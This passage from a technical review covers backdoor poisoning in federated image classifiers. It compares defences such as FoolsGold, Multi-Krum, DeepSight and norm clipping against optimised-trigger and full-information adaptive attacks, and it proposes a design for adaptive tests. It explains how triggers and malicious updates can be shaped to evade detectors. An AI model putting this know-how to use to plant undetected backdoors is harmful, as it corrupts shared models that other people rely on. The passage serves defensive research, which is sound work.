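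FoolsGold was worse than no defence against the fixed trigger, possibly because it reduced the weight of honest clients with similar data and left the attacker with more influence. On FEMNIST without an attack, a model trained with FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. This is consistent with that explanation, but a drop that large could also come from the implementation or its settings.

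Multi-Krum did well partly because the server told it how many attackers were present in each round.

The gradient equation shows why optimised triggers are hard to detect. If the model is still almost certain that a triggered dog image shows a dog, the label "horse" produces errors of nearly −1 for horse and nearly +1 for dog. If the attacker chooses a trigger that already makes the model assign probabilities of 0.6 to horse and 0.4 to dog, the errors shrink to −0.4 and +0.4. The image's features also become more like those of a real horse, so the update starts to resemble one from an honest client with many horse images.

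*BackFed* reports that precision and recall collapse against optimised triggers, but IBA's 100% success doesn't mean that every detector missed it. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 results, Multi-Krum caught 82% of IBA's malicious updates, and the attack still succeeded. Even before any poisoning, optimised triggers could make a model misclassify up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images, and no filter on updates can remove that part of the attack.

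DeepSight's results are clearer evidence about the last-layer signal, although it also uses the models' predictions. On FEMNIST it caught 94% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, 94% with A3FL and 31% with IBA. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 10% even with a fixed trigger, so optimised triggers can't be the main reason for its failure there.

*BackDFL* (2026) tested a different set of defences in networks without a central server and also found that the results depend on the data. On CIFAR-10, the IBA attack succeeded more than 67% of the time against every defence, with both IID and non-IID data. On IID traffic-sign data, six of the defences, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, kept its success rate below 10%.

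None of these attackers adjusted their updates to a particular last-layer rule, and those in *BackFed* didn't know which defence the server used. By contrast, the "full-information" adversary in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) knows the server's defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. The paper's adaptive attacks broke all 13 defences they targeted, including Krum and FLAME, with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with just one.

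### Limits on length, random comparisons and combined defences

The easiest countermeasure is norm clipping, which limits the length of updates and so stops attackers from sending longer ones to make up for the effect they lose through disguise. In a *BackFed* test where attackers scaled up their updates in a single round, norm clipping reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero, while attack success reached 100% under FoolsGold. But clipping does little against attackers who send updates of ordinary length over many rounds, as the table above shows. In *BackDFL*, a defence based on clipping alone was the weakest, with an average attack success of 68.5%.

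Fung and colleagues suggest making the comparison unpredictable, for example by measuring similarity on a random subset of each client's contributions, but they didn't test this. It should help against noise hidden in parameters that the attacker expects the server to ignore, but much less against sybils whose updates differ everywhere, because a random sample of the parameters gives about the same similarity as the full set. For unrelated updates, the cosine over $n$ parameters typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is only 0.04 for a tenth of ResNet-18's last layer.

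Fenaux and colleagues propose combining defences with opposite weaknesses. Their theory describes an attack by $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Detection and robust averaging work when $\delta$ is above a threshold $\delta_1$. Removal, which briefly retrains the finished model on clean data, works when the backdoor is weak and $\delta$ is below a second threshold $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both must aim for the gap between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, which doesn't exist if $\delta_1 \le \delta_2$.

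It is not proven that the gap closes, but three of their combinations, built on Krum, FLAME and a detector called Multi-Metrics, withstood every attack they tried, including the one in which the attacker had full information. This is stronger evidence than any of the tests of FoolsGold, FedGrad or STAR-FL. The combinations require the server to have clean data, here 2,000 images (4% of the training set), which *BackFed* rules out because it conflicts with the privacy that federated learning promises.

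The theory also suggests that last-layer detection might narrow the gap. Fenaux and colleagues measure $\delta$ over the whole model, where unrelated parameters can hide an attack. A detector that reads only the attacked rows might detect an attack at a smaller $\delta$. But an attacker with full information could focus on keeping those few rows ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

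### What a convincing adaptive test would contain

The attacker should know the exact last-layer statistic, its threshold and the history the server keeps, and should train against that statistic directly. Experimenters could vary how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection and plot attack success with and without the defence. A defence would pass if avoiding detection always made the attack fail. Experimenters would also need to report how often an optimised trigger works on a clean model, so that readers don't count those successes as failures of the defence.

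The test should include a lone attacker, several attackers with a shared goal, and the same number with different goals. Keeping the number of attackers per round fixed would separate the effect of having different goals from the effect of having no partner in the round. *Infighting in the Dark* can't separate these two effects. Some attackers should poison every round and others only occasionally, over a run long enough for the trust scores to settle.

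Experimenters should test the server's last-layer check alone before adding clipping, sign voting or retraining. For each version, they should increase the number of malicious clients until the attack succeeds, and report that number with the false positive rate.
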